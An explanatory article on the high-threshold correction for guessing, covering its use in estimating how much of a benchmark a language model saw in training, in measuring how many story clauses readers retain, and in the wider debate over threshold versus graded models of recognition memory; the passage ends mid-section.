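# Estimating how much of a benchmark a language model has already seen: the high-threshold correction from memory research

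## The correction and what it assumes

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers that researchers use to compare language models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists familiar examples such as MMLU, which has thousands of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects; HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with tests to run on the code; and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. An item is one unit of a benchmark, usually one question, and the score is usually the share of items the model gets right. People use the score to predict how the model will do on similar questions it has never seen.

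The forecast goes wrong if the model's training data included the questions. Language models learn from text on the scale of the public internet, and most benchmarks are on the internet too. This overlap is called contamination. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, defines it as the inadvertent inclusion of test items in the text a model first learns from. That definition leaves out deliberate inclusion. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* describes four routes into the training data, and in one of them developers add test items on purpose to climb a leaderboard. The other three are blog posts and teaching materials that work through the questions, automatic collection of the benchmark's own files, and later rounds of training on question-and-answer sets that resemble the benchmark.

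Developers will find it hard to keep benchmark items out of training data. New benchmarks spread quickly across code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out, and even a benchmark with restricted access can enter the training data when one model is trained on another's outputs. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a guide to building valid benchmarks, treats contamination as likely even when developers act in good faith. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting exact copies is not enough, because paraphrases, fragments of solutions and records of discussions can remain.

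If developers published their training data, an outsider could search it and count the benchmark items it contains. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that commercial vendors often do not specify their sources, so an outsider often has only the model's outputs to go on. Some benchmark makers protect a set of items by keeping it private, but this doesn't show how much of the public set a model has seen.

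The outsider wants to know the contamination rate, s, which is the fraction of the benchmark's items that the model saw in training. A verdict of "contaminated" is not very useful because it applies to a benchmark of which the model saw 2% as well as one of which it saw 80%, and the headline score is close to meaningless only at 80%. Even that verdict is hard to reach with existing methods. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a systematic review of 55 studies that found no detection method that works reliably across types of contamination, kinds of access to the model and stages of training. That makes a formula from psychology appealing, since it turns a recognition score and a guessing rate into a percentage.

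### Seeing an item, recognising it, and answering it

A model has seen an item if the item was in its training data. It recognises the item if it identifies it in a test, for instance by picking the original wording of a question out of several rewordings. It answers correctly because it has seen the item if it gets the answer right and would otherwise have got it wrong.

Having read a question, recognising its wording and answering it correctly do not always go together. A model may have read a question once, among trillions of words, and retained nothing of it. It may have read the question on a forum where nobody posted the answer, so it might recognise the wording but do no better on the benchmark. Or it may have read only a worked solution to a very similar question, and so answer correctly without recognising the original wording. *Beyond the Black Box* reports experiments in which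 noisy or altered copies of test items raised performance almost as much as clean ones. A capable model also gets many items right without any help from memory.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* mentions a test that isolates recognition fairly well. Testers masked wrong answer options in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess them. Knowing the subject would not reveal which wrong answers an examiner chose, so the natural explanation is that the models had already seen the questions. The test does not show whether this exposure affected their answers to the questions.

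The contamination rate counts seen items, while the correction starts from recognition. Most of what can go wrong happens in the step between them.

### Deriving the correction

Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem when testing people's memory. In an example from *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026), someone studies 25 faces and later has to say whether each face in a test was on the list. If the test contains only those 25 faces, a person with a perfect memory and an amnesiac who says "yes" to everything will both score 100%. The experimenter therefore adds 25 new faces as foils, which are unseen items placed beside or among the seen ones. (In tests on text, a foil can also be an altered version of a seen item.) The hit rate, H, is the share of seen items that the person calls seen, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of unseen items that they call seen. Wixted's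 imaginary participant says "old" to 21 of the 25 old faces and to 4 of the 25 new ones, so H = 0.84 and F = 0.16.

How many of those 21 faces did the participant actually remember? The threshold model gives an answer by way of a drastic simplification. When a seen item comes up, the person either remembers it, with probability d, and says "seen", or has no memory of it whatever and guesses. A guess comes out as "seen" with probability g. When a foil comes up there is nothing to remember, so the person always guesses. The detection rate is d, the guessing rate is g, and the two observable rates follow:

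H = d + (1 − d)g

F = g

Putting F in place of g in the first line gives H = d + F − dF. Move F to the left and the right-hand side becomes d(1 − F), so

d = (H − F) / (1 − F)

For the face test, this is 0.68 / 0.84, or 0.81. The participant remembered about 20 of the 25 old faces and correctly guessed roughly one of the other five or so.

The full name is the one-high-threshold model. Kellen, Erdfelder and colleagues (2016), in *The ignored alternative*, explain that the threshold is "high" because only a real signal can cross it, whereas noise could sometimes cross a low one. They trace the idea to psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensation, and to work by Stevens, Morgan and Volkmann in 1941 and by Blackwell in 1953. Researchers in that field asked whether an observer had detected a faint light or sound or was just saying so. According to the National Academies'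 *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias*, the high-threshold model dominated thinking about detection until the 1950s.

Multiple-choice tests led to the same algebra by a separate path. Suppose each item has m options, and an examinee who does not know the answer picks one at random. The guessing rate is then 1/m, and nobody needs to measure it. Accuracy is A = d + (1 − d)/m, where d is now the share of items the examinee knows, and solving for d gives

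d = (A − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

*Using guess*, Sood's guide to software that adjusts quiz scores in surveys, gives an example with four answer options. Of 100 respondents, 30 answer correctly and 70 do not. If everyone who was wrong was guessing, and guessers are wrong three times in four, then 70 × 4/3, or about 93 people, were guessing. That leaves only 6.7% who knew the answer, although 30% got it right. The formula gives the same figure directly: (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.067. Sood is counting people who know one fact, but the calculation is the same for one language model answering 100 items.

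Examiners usually write the correction in terms of right and wrong answers. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives it as R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number right, W the number wrong and C the number of options (m above). His example is an examinee with 25 right, 12 wrong and 13 blank on a test with five options per item. Blind guessing on such a test yields one right answer for every four wrong ones, so 12 wrong answers imply 3 lucky guesses, and the score drops from 25 to 22. When there are no blanks, dividing the corrected score by the number of items gives (A − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

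When each question has two options, the rule simplifies to the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early handbook, reports two studies that found these scores less reliable than a plain count of right answers, and another that found them more valid in four out of five longer examinations.

Frary thinks "correction for guessing", the standard name, is a bad one. Examiners adopted the procedure because multiple-choice scores looked too high compared with scores on fill-in-the-blank tests, and the correction brought the two closer together. He objects that we can't treat the corrected scores as what people would have scored if guessing were impossible, since an examinee may recognise an answer they could not have produced. People also use the name for different formulas. Wixted uses "recognition corrected for guessing" for (H −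 F)/(1 − F), whereas Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring memory is harder than you think*, use "standard correction for guessing" for H − F.

That difference also follows from a threshold model, the two-high-threshold model, which McAdoo, Key and Gronlund describe in *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory*. In this model, a person can also detect that a new item is new, and guesses only when neither kind of detection happens. If both kinds have the same probability d, then H = d + (1 − d)g as before, but F = (1 − d)g, so d = H − F. The choice of model affects the estimated detection rate. In one condition of *Adaptive memory*, an experiment on recognising words, people said "yes" to 85% of the studied words and 17% of the foils. The one-high-threshold formula gives 82%, and the two-high-threshold formula gives 68%. A single pair of rates cannot show which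 model is right, because each has two unknowns and will fit any pair in which the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate.

### From detection to contamination

In the face experiment, the experimenter knows which faces the participant saw. Every old item was seen, so the only unknown is the fraction the participant remembers, which is d. With a benchmark, nobody outside the developer knows which items the model saw. There are then two unknowns, how many items the model saw and how many of those it remembers, and one formula can't determine both.

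Let the model have seen a fraction s of the items, and let it recognise each seen item with probability d. Give it a recognition test on every item, say a choice between the original wording and some altered versions. Its correct responses come from three places:

- items it saw and recognises, a share sd of the benchmark
- items it saw but does not recognise, where it guesses correctly: s(1 − d)g
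- items it never saw, where it also guesses correctly: (1 − s)g

The guessing terms add up to g(s − sd + 1 − s), which is g(1 − sd). Total accuracy is therefore

A = sd + (1 − sd)g

This has the same form as the equation for the face test, with sd standing where d stood. Applying the correction gives

(A − g) / (1 − g) = sd

So the correction returns the product of the contamination rate and the detection rate. It does not return s.

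If a model saw half of a benchmark (s = 0.5) and recognises 87% of what it saw, its accuracy on a four-option recognition test will be 0.435 + 0.565 × 0.25, or 57.6%. The correction turns this into 43.5%. Reporting that as the contamination rate would understate it by 6.5 points, which may be tolerable. But a model would also score 57.6% if it saw 87% of the benchmark and recognised half of what it saw, or if it saw all of it and recognised 43.5%, so the recognition score alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

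Because d is at most 1, the corrected figure is a lower bound. If the other assumptions hold, the model saw at least 43.5% of the items, apart from sampling error. Turning this bound into an estimate requires dividing it by a value of d obtained separately, such as from items the model is known to have seen. An investigator can also solve for s directly, but this requires two more measurements, H and F on items of known status.

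The correction increases sampling error. If the n tested items are a random sample from a much larger benchmark, the standard error of A is √(A(1 − A)/n), and the correction divides it by 1 − g. With 100 items and an accuracy of 57.6%, the standard error of A is 4.9 points, and dividing by 0.75 gives 6.6 points for the corrected figure. A 95% interval for sd then runs from about 31% to 56%. Dividing by 0.87, treated as exact, gives an interval for s from 35% to 65%. Reducing the standard error of the corrected figure to 2 points takes about 1,100 items.

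Sampling error matters more when scores are low. If the 30% in Sood's example had come from a single model on 100 items, the corrected 6.7% would have a standard error of 6.1 points, making it hard to distinguish from zero. The corrected score can also be negative. For example, 20% correct on four-option questions becomes −6.7%. This may be due to chance, or something may be pulling the model towards the wrong options, which the formula doesn't account for. If g is estimated from a sample of foils rather than set by the number of options, its sampling error adds to the uncertainty in all of these estimates.

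### What has to be true

The threshold model assumes that memory is all-or-none. An item that the person or language model fails to detect must leave no trace, a condition that McAdoo and colleagues call "complete information loss". The main alternative, signal detection theory, treats memory as graded. Every item has some strength of familiarity, and the judge says "seen" when that strength is above a chosen cut-off. Psychologists still disagree about which model describes people better, though much of the evidence supports the graded model.

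The two accounts give different results when participants use different cut-offs for saying "old". Wixted compares the first participant with another who says "old" to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones. On the simplest graded account, their memories are equally good and the second participant just has a laxer cut-off. The threshold correction gives 81% for the first and 96% for the second. A language model that readily answers "yes, I have seen this" could gain 15 points of apparent memory in the same way.

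Next, the guessing rate has to be the same for forgotten items as for unseen ones. The derivation used a single g for both, and this is what allowed the guessing terms to collapse so neatly. Suppose instead that a seen item which the model fails to recognise still feels slightly more familiar than its foils, so that the model guesses correctly on such items at a higher rate, g′. The correction then returns

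sd + s(1 − d)(g′ − g) / (1 − g)

The extra term matters mainly when detection is poor. If s = 0.5, d = 0.4, g = 0.25 and g′ = 0.5, the true product of s and d is 20%, but the correction returns 30%. Whether to call this an error is partly a matter of taste. The extra 10 points do come from items the model saw, but they are not part of the detection rate as the threshold model defines it.

The correction also needs the right value of g, and 1/m is often wrong. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption that examinees either know the answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". The usual reason is partial knowledge. Frary imagines an examinee who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option items but can rule out one wrong option on each. Guessing among the remaining three gives 5 right and 10 wrong on average, and the formula credits the examinee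 with 1⅔ items, or 11% of the test. Similarly, a model that had seen none of a benchmark, but could tell that one of the three altered versions of each item was a clumsy rewrite, would get a contamination estimate of 11%. The Educational Testing Service's *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* lists other problems that weaken the formula, including a habit of favouring certain answer positions and a lack of independence between items.

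Ordinary benchmark answers are a poor input to the correction because a model can answer correctly without having seen the items. Suppose a model saw no items and gets 60% of a four-option benchmark right because it knows the subject. With g set at 25%, the correction gives 47%. That is a rough estimate of how much the model knows, but it is wrong as a contamination rate, since the true rate is zero. To estimate contamination, g would have to be the clean score, which is the accuracy the model would have had if it had seen none of the items, and anyone who had that score would have little need for the correction. A recognition test avoids this circularity only to the extent that knowing the subject doesn't help the model spot the original wording.

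The last assumption is that all items have the same detection rate. Memory researchers know that this is not true for people, and have built models that account for it. *Bayesian modeling of item heterogeneity in dichotomous recognition memory data* extends the two-high-threshold model so that detection depends on both the item's difficulty and the person's ability. Variation in d across items does not by itself make the product sd wrong, because the correction then returns s times the average detection rate among the seen items.

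Dividing by d underestimates contamination if d was measured on items that are easier to recognise than the benchmark's seen items. Suppose an investigator measures d = 0.87 on items that are certain to have been in the training data. Those items will tend to be famous and widely copied online, and a model probably recognises them more easily than an obscure question that appeared once in its training data. If the average detection rate over the benchmark's seen items is really 0.58, and the model saw half the benchmark, the correction returns 29%. Dividing by 0.87 then gives a contamination rate of 33%, when the true rate is 50%. A larger sample would not remove this error, but it would make the investigator more confident in the 33%.

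## Counting the story details that readers remember

An experimenter knows what people have read, so the correction gives the detection rate on its own. Georgiou, Can and colleagues (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Study Human Memory for Meaningful Narratives*, used it to estimate how many details of a story people retain after one reading. Even in this easier setting, the estimate depends a lot on the foils.

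The study's unit was the clause, the smallest piece of text that still helps tell the story, such as "and I started yelling". The study used eight first-person stories of 18 to 130 clauses. Two came from interviews with real people, including one about a boy scout who gets cramps and nearly drowns. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the other six based on real stories, keeping the number of clauses but changing the events. The text scrolled across the screen at about 12 characters a second, so readers couldn't reread it. The shortest story took about a minute and the longest about ten.

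About 200 people read each story online. Half of them then wrote down all they could remember, and GPT-4 checked which clauses their accounts contained. (On a separate test story, its estimates of how often people recalled each clause correlated at 0.94 with the average of three human scorers.) The other half took a recognition test, in which they saw ten clauses one at a time and said whether each had been in the story. The program drew these at random from a pool of all the true clauses and an equal number of foils, clauses that were not in the story, which GPT-4 had also written.

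Ten questions are too few to measure how much any one reader remembers, since only about five would be foils. Georgiou and colleagues therefore pooled the answers across readers, which gives around 500 answers on true clauses and 500 on foils for each story.

### From "yes" answers to a number of clauses

Let L be the number of clauses in the story and M the number that readers retain, so that M/L is the detection rate. Georgiou and colleagues assume that a reader who retains a clause always recognises it, and otherwise says "yes" as often as they would to a foil. The threshold correction then becomes

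M/L = (H − F) / (1 − F)

Suppose a story has 100 clauses, and readers say "yes" to 80% of the true clauses and 20% of the foils. Then M/L = (0.8 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.75, so M is 75. This matches the 80% figure, because readers would say "yes" to the 75 clauses they remember and to 5 (20%) of the 25 they have forgotten, which makes 80. With 500 independent answers about true clauses and 500 about foils, the standard error of M would be about 2.3 clauses.

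Pooling could add a bias of its own if people who remember little are more inclined to guess "yes" than others. Suppose half the readers retain 80% of the clauses and never guess "yes", while the other half retain 20% and guess "yes" 60% of the time. The average reader retains 50%, but the pooled rates are H = 0.74 and F = 0.30, so the correction gives 63%.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers avoided estimating F. In *Fundamental Law of Memory Recall*, Naim, Katkov and colleagues (2019) showed people a list of random words, then showed them one of those words beside a new one and asked which had been on the list. Someone who has forgotten the old word should pick it half the time, so g = 1/2 by design. If c is the proportion of correct choices, the correction becomes M = L(2c − 1). With 100 words and 87.5% correct, M is again 75. This works well for random words because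 someone who has forgotten the old word has no reason to favor either one, but clauses from a story are less interchangeable.

### What happened when the clauses were scrambled

M rose roughly in proportion to story length. In a follow-up from the same group, *Random Tree Model of Meaningful Memory*, Zhong, Can and colleagues (2024) put the retained share at about 70%, which would be 13 clauses of the shortest story and 91 of the longest. The number of clauses people recalled also grew roughly linearly with length, although the journal version of the study, *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives*, adds that people tended to summarise the longer stories rather than recall precise details.

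For four of the stories, other participants read the same clauses in random order. Recall dropped sharply, to below the level the research group had found for lists of unrelated words with the same M, but M hardly changed. Georgiou and colleagues conclude that a story's structure has little effect on whether its clauses get into memory, and matters mainly when people try to retell it. Readers of the scrambled versions tended to put the clauses back into roughly their original order, so they were evidently still trying to make a story out of them.

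Problems with the foils are unlikely to undermine the finding that growth is linear. If the foils were somewhat too easy to reject, and equally so for every story, M would always be too high but would still grow in a straight line. The same problem could make the figure of 70% wrong.

### A foil has to behave like a forgotten clause

The formula uses the rate at which readers say "yes" to true clauses they have forgotten. Nobody can observe this rate, because a "yes" to a forgotten clause looks the same as a "yes" to a remembered one. Readers can't have seen the foils, so a "yes" to a foil can't come from memory, and the false-alarm rate is used instead. This is valid only if readers are as likely to say "yes" to a foil as to a forgotten clause.

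If readers of the invented story retain 75 clauses and say "yes" to 20% of the ones they have forgotten, then H = 0.8. With H fixed, the corrected estimate depends on the foils. If they are so implausible that readers accept just 5% of them, the correction gives 0.75/0.95, or 79 clauses. If they are so close to the text that readers accept 60%, it gives 0.20/0.40, or 50 clauses. A foil about dolphins in the boy scout story would lead to an overestimate. Rewording a true clause to make a foil would lead to an underestimate, since a reader who remembers the original may well accept the rewording.

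More generally, if g is the true "yes" rate on forgotten clauses, then

estimated share forgotten = true share forgotten × (1 − g) / (1 − F)

So implausible foils inflate the estimate most when readers have forgotten a lot. In the example above, foils that nobody accepted could raise the estimate only from 75 to 80. But if readers retain 20 clauses and say "yes" to half of the other 80, the hit rate is 0.6, and foils that nobody accepted would give an M of 60, three times the truth. The estimate for a language model that recognises only a small part of a benchmark is open to the same large error.

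The effect can be large. In *Script processing in a natural situation*, by Nakamura, Graesser and colleagues (1985), a lecturer performed ten actions in front of each of two classes, 40 students in all. Five of the actions were typical of a lecture, such as pointing to the blackboard, and five were not, such as sipping coffee. Each class saw a different ten, and a surprise test listed all twenty, so the actions one class had seen were foils for the other. Students said "yes" to 66% of the typical actions they had seen and 62% of those they hadn't. For the untypical actions, the figures were 56% and 23%. After the correction, the detection rates are 11% for typical actions and 43% for untypical ones.

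If the experimenters had used only untypical actions as foils, the same 66% hit rate on typical actions would have given an estimate of (0.66 − 0.23)/0.77, or 56%, five times the figure with matched foils. Testing untypical actions against typical foils would have given −16%.

The foils can still be good despite the very high false-alarm rate of 62%. Students seem to have filled in typical actions from their general idea of what lecturers do, and they would presumably do this as much for a typical action they had seen and forgotten as for one that never happened. The design is good because the same actions serve as seen items for one class and foils for the other, which evens out differences in plausibility. Georgiou and colleagues did not have this safeguard, because each of their clauses was either always true or always a foil. One could add it by writing two versions of a story, each omitting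 some clauses that appear in the other.

The lecture results also cast doubt on Georgiou and colleagues' conclusion that recognition depends little on a clause's importance to the story. They sorted the clauses by how often people recalled them and found that the hit rates of the most and least recalled groups differed by less than 0.15. But in the lecture, typical actions had a higher hit rate than atypical ones even though corrected memory for them was about a quarter as good. Graesser, Gordon and Sawyer (1979), in *Recognition memory for typical and atypical actions in scripted activities*, had already found with written passages that an action's typicality predicted false alarms but not hits. Important and minor clauses could likewise have similar hit rates even if people remembered them quite differently, and testing this would require foils matched to each group.

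### Were the foils plausible enough?

Georgiou and colleagues gave GPT-4 the numbered clauses of each story and asked for new ones to go between them, numbered 1.5, 2.5 and so on. The new clauses had to be of roughly the same length and introduce new plot elements that made sense in the story. This avoids clauses that obviously don't belong, and is probably much better than borrowing clauses from an unrelated story.

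It may not be enough, though. The supplement to the journal article, *Human Memory for Meaningful Narratives* (2025), includes sample foils for a story about a man whose brother stabs him in the head during an argument. Participants did not read this story, which was a template for two of the others. The narrator talks in fragments, such as "and twisted it up behind him", while the foils are tidy written sentences, such as "He just smirked at me, clearly enjoying the attention." A reader who had forgotten a clause could still notice that it, unlike the foils, sounded like the narrator. If the foils for the real test had the same fault, F would be too low and M too high.

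Some of the sample foils have the opposite problem. The narrator says he started bleeding "like a pig", and the foil that follows is "I could feel the warmth of my blood soaking through my clothes." A reader who remembers the bleeding could easily accept this, which would push F up and M down. The two errors may partly cancel, but we can't tell from the false-alarm rate alone.

M may also be too high because the stories contain repetition. The boy scout story mentions the 50-yard dash twice in nearly the same words, and "They leave me" comes straight after a clause in which the other boys keep going. A reader who has forgotten one clause of such a pair can often say "yes" because they remember the other. The foils had to avoid repetition and add something new, so readers would be less likely to say "yes" to them for this reason.

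The comparison between intact and scrambled stories is less exposed, since a fault that affected both equally would not create or hide a difference. But the effect might be unequal. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the high false-alarm rate for typical actions to inferences that people make while following a familiar kind of event. People can make more inferences when they read a story intact than when they read it in pieces, so they may find a plausible foil more tempting. If those inferences raised F by more than they raised the "yes" rate on forgotten clauses, M would be too low for the intact stories and could hide a real benefit of reading the clauses in order. Separate hit and false-alarm rates for the two conditions would help to check this and would be more informative than M.

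### Retained, or merely familiar?

Georgiou and colleagues describe clauses as retained or encoded in memory, and their equation treats retention as all-or-none, so a reader either retains a clause or responds to it as they would to a foil. But a clause may also feel familiar to someone who has no idea where it belonged in the story. That could be part of the reason scrambling did so little harm to recognition.

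*Recollection and Familiarity* (Yonelinas, Aly and colleagues, 2010) describes a model of recognition with a threshold process and a graded one. Recollection, which means retrieving some detail of the original experience, has a threshold. People may recollect more or less about an item, but below the threshold, recollection doesn't help them tell old items from new ones. Familiarity is graded, as in signal detection theory. People call an item "old" if they recollect it or it feels familiar enough.

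The invented rates of 80% and 20% fit this model too. Suppose readers recollect 50 of the 100 clauses and say "yes" to 60% of the rest because those clauses feel familiar, while only 20% of the foils feel familiar enough for a "yes". The hit rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the correction still gives M = 75. Readers recollect only 50 of those 75 clauses. The formula adds the other 25 because the remaining clauses feel more familiar than the foils, so "retained" is too definite a word for those 25.

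The supplement also uses a graded measure, d′, to check that answering earlier questions did not impair performance on later ones. In signal detection theory, d′ is the distance between the average familiarity of old and new items. It did not change significantly over the ten questions. In the invented example, d′ is 1.68. On the simplest graded account, the result depends on the cut-off, as it did for Wixted's two participants. With the same d′, M would be 49 for readers who accepted only 5% of foils and 91 for readers who accepted half. On this account, these readers have no fixed number of retained clauses for M to estimate.

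The best evidence that M is still useful comes from the word lists. From a model of how people search their memory, Naim and colleagues derived a formula with no adjustable parameters, in which someone with M words in memory recalls √(3πM/2) of them on average, or about 19 when M is 75. People who saw each word for 1.5 seconds retained and recalled more than people who saw it for one second, but both groups recalled close to the number that the formula predicted from their M. This would be surprising if M were badly wrong, although the square root means the test is not very sensitive to errors in M. Overstating M by a fifth raises the predicted recall by only about 10%.

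For stories, the exact size of M matters more. Zhong and colleagues estimate from people's retellings that only about half of a story's clauses enter the organised memory that people recall it from. They compare this with the 70% from the recognition tests and infer that people retain some clauses without integrating them into the story. They may be right, but some of the 20-point gap could come from foils that were too easy to reject or clauses that merely felt familiar.

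## Word lists and object displays: is recognition all-or-none?

Suppose people study a list of words, and the experimenter then asks them to say "old" only when they are very sure. If they either remember a word or guess, they will guess "old" less often, but the corrected score will stay the same. If their memories are graded, the corrected score will fall. Psychologists have run versions of this test since the 1960s, first with word lists and later also with brief displays of coloured objects.

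### A straight line or a curve

One pair of hit and false-alarm rates can't distinguish the two accounts, so experimenters need several. To get them, they make participants more or less willing to say "old" without changing what anyone studied, then plot each hit rate against its false-alarm rate. Psychologists call this plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

Under the one-high-threshold model behind the correction, the hit rate is H = d + (1 − d)F, where d is the probability of detecting an old item and F is the false-alarm rate. How cautious people are about calling items old changes F but not d, so plotting H against F gives a straight line. The line runs from a hit rate of d with no false alarms to the top right corner, where people call everything old. The two-high-threshold model, in which people can also detect that an item is new, gives a different straight line, H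 = d + F, if both kinds of detection are equally likely.

Signal detection theory predicts a curve. In its simplest version, the familiarity of new items follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the familiarity of old items follows the same distribution shifted up by d′. People say "old" when an item's familiarity exceeds a cut-off c, so

F = 1 − Φ(c)

H = 1 − Φ(c − d′)

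where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. As the cut-off falls, the points travel from the bottom left corner to the top right along an arch. The arch is symmetrical if old and new items vary equally in familiarity. It is lopsided if old items vary more, perhaps because people paid more attention to some words than to others.

The accounts' predictions differ most for very cautious participants. Under the threshold account, a participant who never guesses makes no false alarms and still has a hit rate of d. A participant under the graded account can eliminate the last few false alarms only by giving up nearly all the hits.

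### One memory, three corrected scores

The table shows what happens in a graded memory with a d′ of 1 when the cut-off is two, one or zero standard deviations above the average new item.

| Cut-off | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | (H − F)/(1 − F) | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 14% | 14% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 41% | 34% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 84.1% | 68% | 34% |

Every row describes the same memory, but under the threshold correction, the laxest person appears to remember almost five times as much as the most cautious one. More extreme cut-offs could produce any estimate between 0 and 100%. The simple difference H − F is a little better, since it peaks at 38% when the cut-off is halfway between the two averages and falls on either side.

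The opposite mistake, calculating d′ when memory is really all-or-none, is just as easy to make. Suppose the detection rate is 41% and people have the same three false-alarm rates. Their hit rates will be 42%, 50% and 70%, and the corrected score will be 41% each time. But d′ will be 1.80, 1.00 and 0.53, so a psychologist who uses it may conclude that people with a lax criterion have poor memories.

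Assuming that old and new items vary equally exaggerates the problem somewhat for word lists, where old items usually vary more. But if old items have a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.25, the three corrected scores are 26%, 50% and 68%, which is still a large change for a score that is supposed to correct for guessing.

Snodgrass and Corwin (1988), in *Pragmatics of measuring recognition memory*, compared ways of scoring recognition tests, with applications to dementia and amnesia, and concluded that using any index of performance means assuming an underlying model. In their data, the signal detection measure and the two-high-threshold measure of memory gave identical results, which is to be expected when the groups are about equally cautious. But they warned that even acceptable models can lead to different conclusions about patterns of learning and forgetting.

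### Why confidence ratings did not settle it

The easiest way to get several points on an ROC curve is to ask people how confident they are, because one test session then yields the whole curve. The experimenter first counts only the "sure old" answers as old, which gives the hit rate and false-alarm rate for the most cautious responding. Counting the "probably old" answers as well gives the next point, and so on down the scale.

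Curves from ratings are almost always bowed, as *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition* notes in discussing eyewitness memory. Murdock reported bowed curves for word recognition as early as 1965, and for decades most memory researchers took such curves as strong evidence against thresholds.

An all-or-none memory can also produce a bowed curve if people don't give the top rating to every word they remember, and this weakens the evidence. Suppose participants detect half the old words. They rate 60% of these "sure old" and the other 40% "probably old", because they are modest or want to use the whole scale. They guess on the remaining words, old and new, and rate 5% of them "sure old", 25% "probably old" and the rest "new".

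If the experimenter counts only the "sure old" answers, the false-alarm rate is 5% and the hit rate is 32.5%, so the corrected score is 29%. If the experimenter counts every "old" answer, the rates are 30% and 65%, and the corrected score is 50%, which is the true value. The two scores differ by 21 points even though the memory is all-or-none.

Bröder and Schütz (2009), in *Recognition ROCs are curvilinear—or are they?*, argued that researchers should therefore look at plain "old" or "new" answers and change people's caution directly. They fitted both kinds of model to pooled data from 59 earlier experiments. Signal detection tended to fit better, but the misfit of the two-high-threshold model was not reliably significant. They then ran three experiments in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the test words were old. People say "old" more readily when most of the words are old, so this gave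 five points without a rating scale, and the points fell on straight lines.

Dube and Rotello (2012), in *Binary ROCs in perception and recognition memory are curved*, objected that most of the 59 experiments had only two levels of caution. Two points always lie on a straight line, so these experiments couldn't show whether the ROC was curved. The experiments with three or more points favoured signal detection, as did two new experiments in which Dube and Rotello misled people about the share of old words instead of changing it.

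In *Beyond ROC curvature*, Dube, Starns and colleagues (2012) also varied how often participants studied each word. Participants saw half the old words once (weak words) and the other half five times in one experiment or ten times in another (strong words). The share of old words on the test again took five values. Each model had to fit the curves for weak and strong words together, using the same false alarms for both. Signal detection fit them better than the two-high-threshold model. Changing people's caution also changed how long they took to answer. The diffusion model, a version of signal detection in which evidence builds up over time until it reaches a boundary, described these changes well.

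### The case for thresholds

Defenders of threshold models replied, with good reason, that a model may fit better only because it is more flexible. If a model could fit almost any set of points, fitting the observed ones is weak evidence for it. The usual penalty for flexibility counts parameters, but two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in the range of data they can fit. The unequal-variance version of signal detection turned out to be very flexible.

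The defenders then compared ten models on the answers of 186 people from experiments by both camps, penalizing each model for the range of data it could fit. The two-high-threshold model with equal detection rates was best for 48% of people, the one-high-threshold model for 24%, and the two-high-threshold model with separate detection rates for 18%. Each of the other seven was best for less than 4%. Many of these results could reflect sparse data, which tend to favor simple models. But among the 49 people for whom none of the simplest models was best, the two-high-threshold model with separate rates was best for 67%.

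This is the strongest evidence for all-or-none memory from ROC curves, though it isn't decisive. The same kind of analysis on pooled data from 41 data sets did not clearly favour either model. The fitting method can also change the result. In Bröder and Schütz's third experiment, the threshold model fits better for 23 of 40 people under maximum likelihood, but signal detection fits better for 24 of the same 40 under linear regression.

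It also supports the threshold correction less than one might hope. When the researchers added up the fits for all 186 people, the one-high-threshold model behind the correction fell to seventh of ten. The top three were all versions of the two-high-threshold model. If such a model is true and people detect 50% of both old and new items, those who never guess "old" get a corrected score of 50%. Those who guess "old" half the time have a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, which gives a corrected score of 67%. So the corrected score can depend on how cautious people are even if memory is all-or-none.

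Another argument for thresholds does not depend on the shape of the curve. If memory is all-or-none, the only effect of extra study should be that people detect words more often. Their confidence ratings should be a mixture of two fixed patterns, one for detected words and one for guesses, and only the proportions of the mixture should change with study. If memory is graded, the patterns themselves should shift as words become more familiar.

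Province and Rouder (2012), in *Evidence for discrete-state processing in recognition memory*, tested this with words that people had studied to different degrees. Participants chose between an old and a new word and rated their confidence. The mixture described the results better than signal detection did, both in this study and in a replication that also examined response times. The test is attractive because it lets people use the rating scale however they like, as long as they use it the same way for every detected word.

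Kellen and Klauer (2015), in *Signal detection and threshold modeling of confidence-rating ROCs*, looked at how confident people were about studied words that they failed to recognise. Under a high-threshold model, these words all come from the guessing state, so having studied a word should not affect how sure people are that it is new. On the simplest graded account, a well-studied word that someone misses will usually have fallen just short of the cut-off, so they should be less sure that it is new. The results favoured discrete states, according to the University of Basel.

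### What is left of a missed word

Other tests suggest that people do retain something about words they fail to recognise. Kellen and Klauer themselves reported one in 2014, which Kellen and colleagues describe in their paper on low thresholds. People studied half the words once and half three times. They then saw one studied word among several new ones and ranked them all by how likely each was to be old. In one experiment 22 people ranked four words at a time, and in another 23 ranked three.

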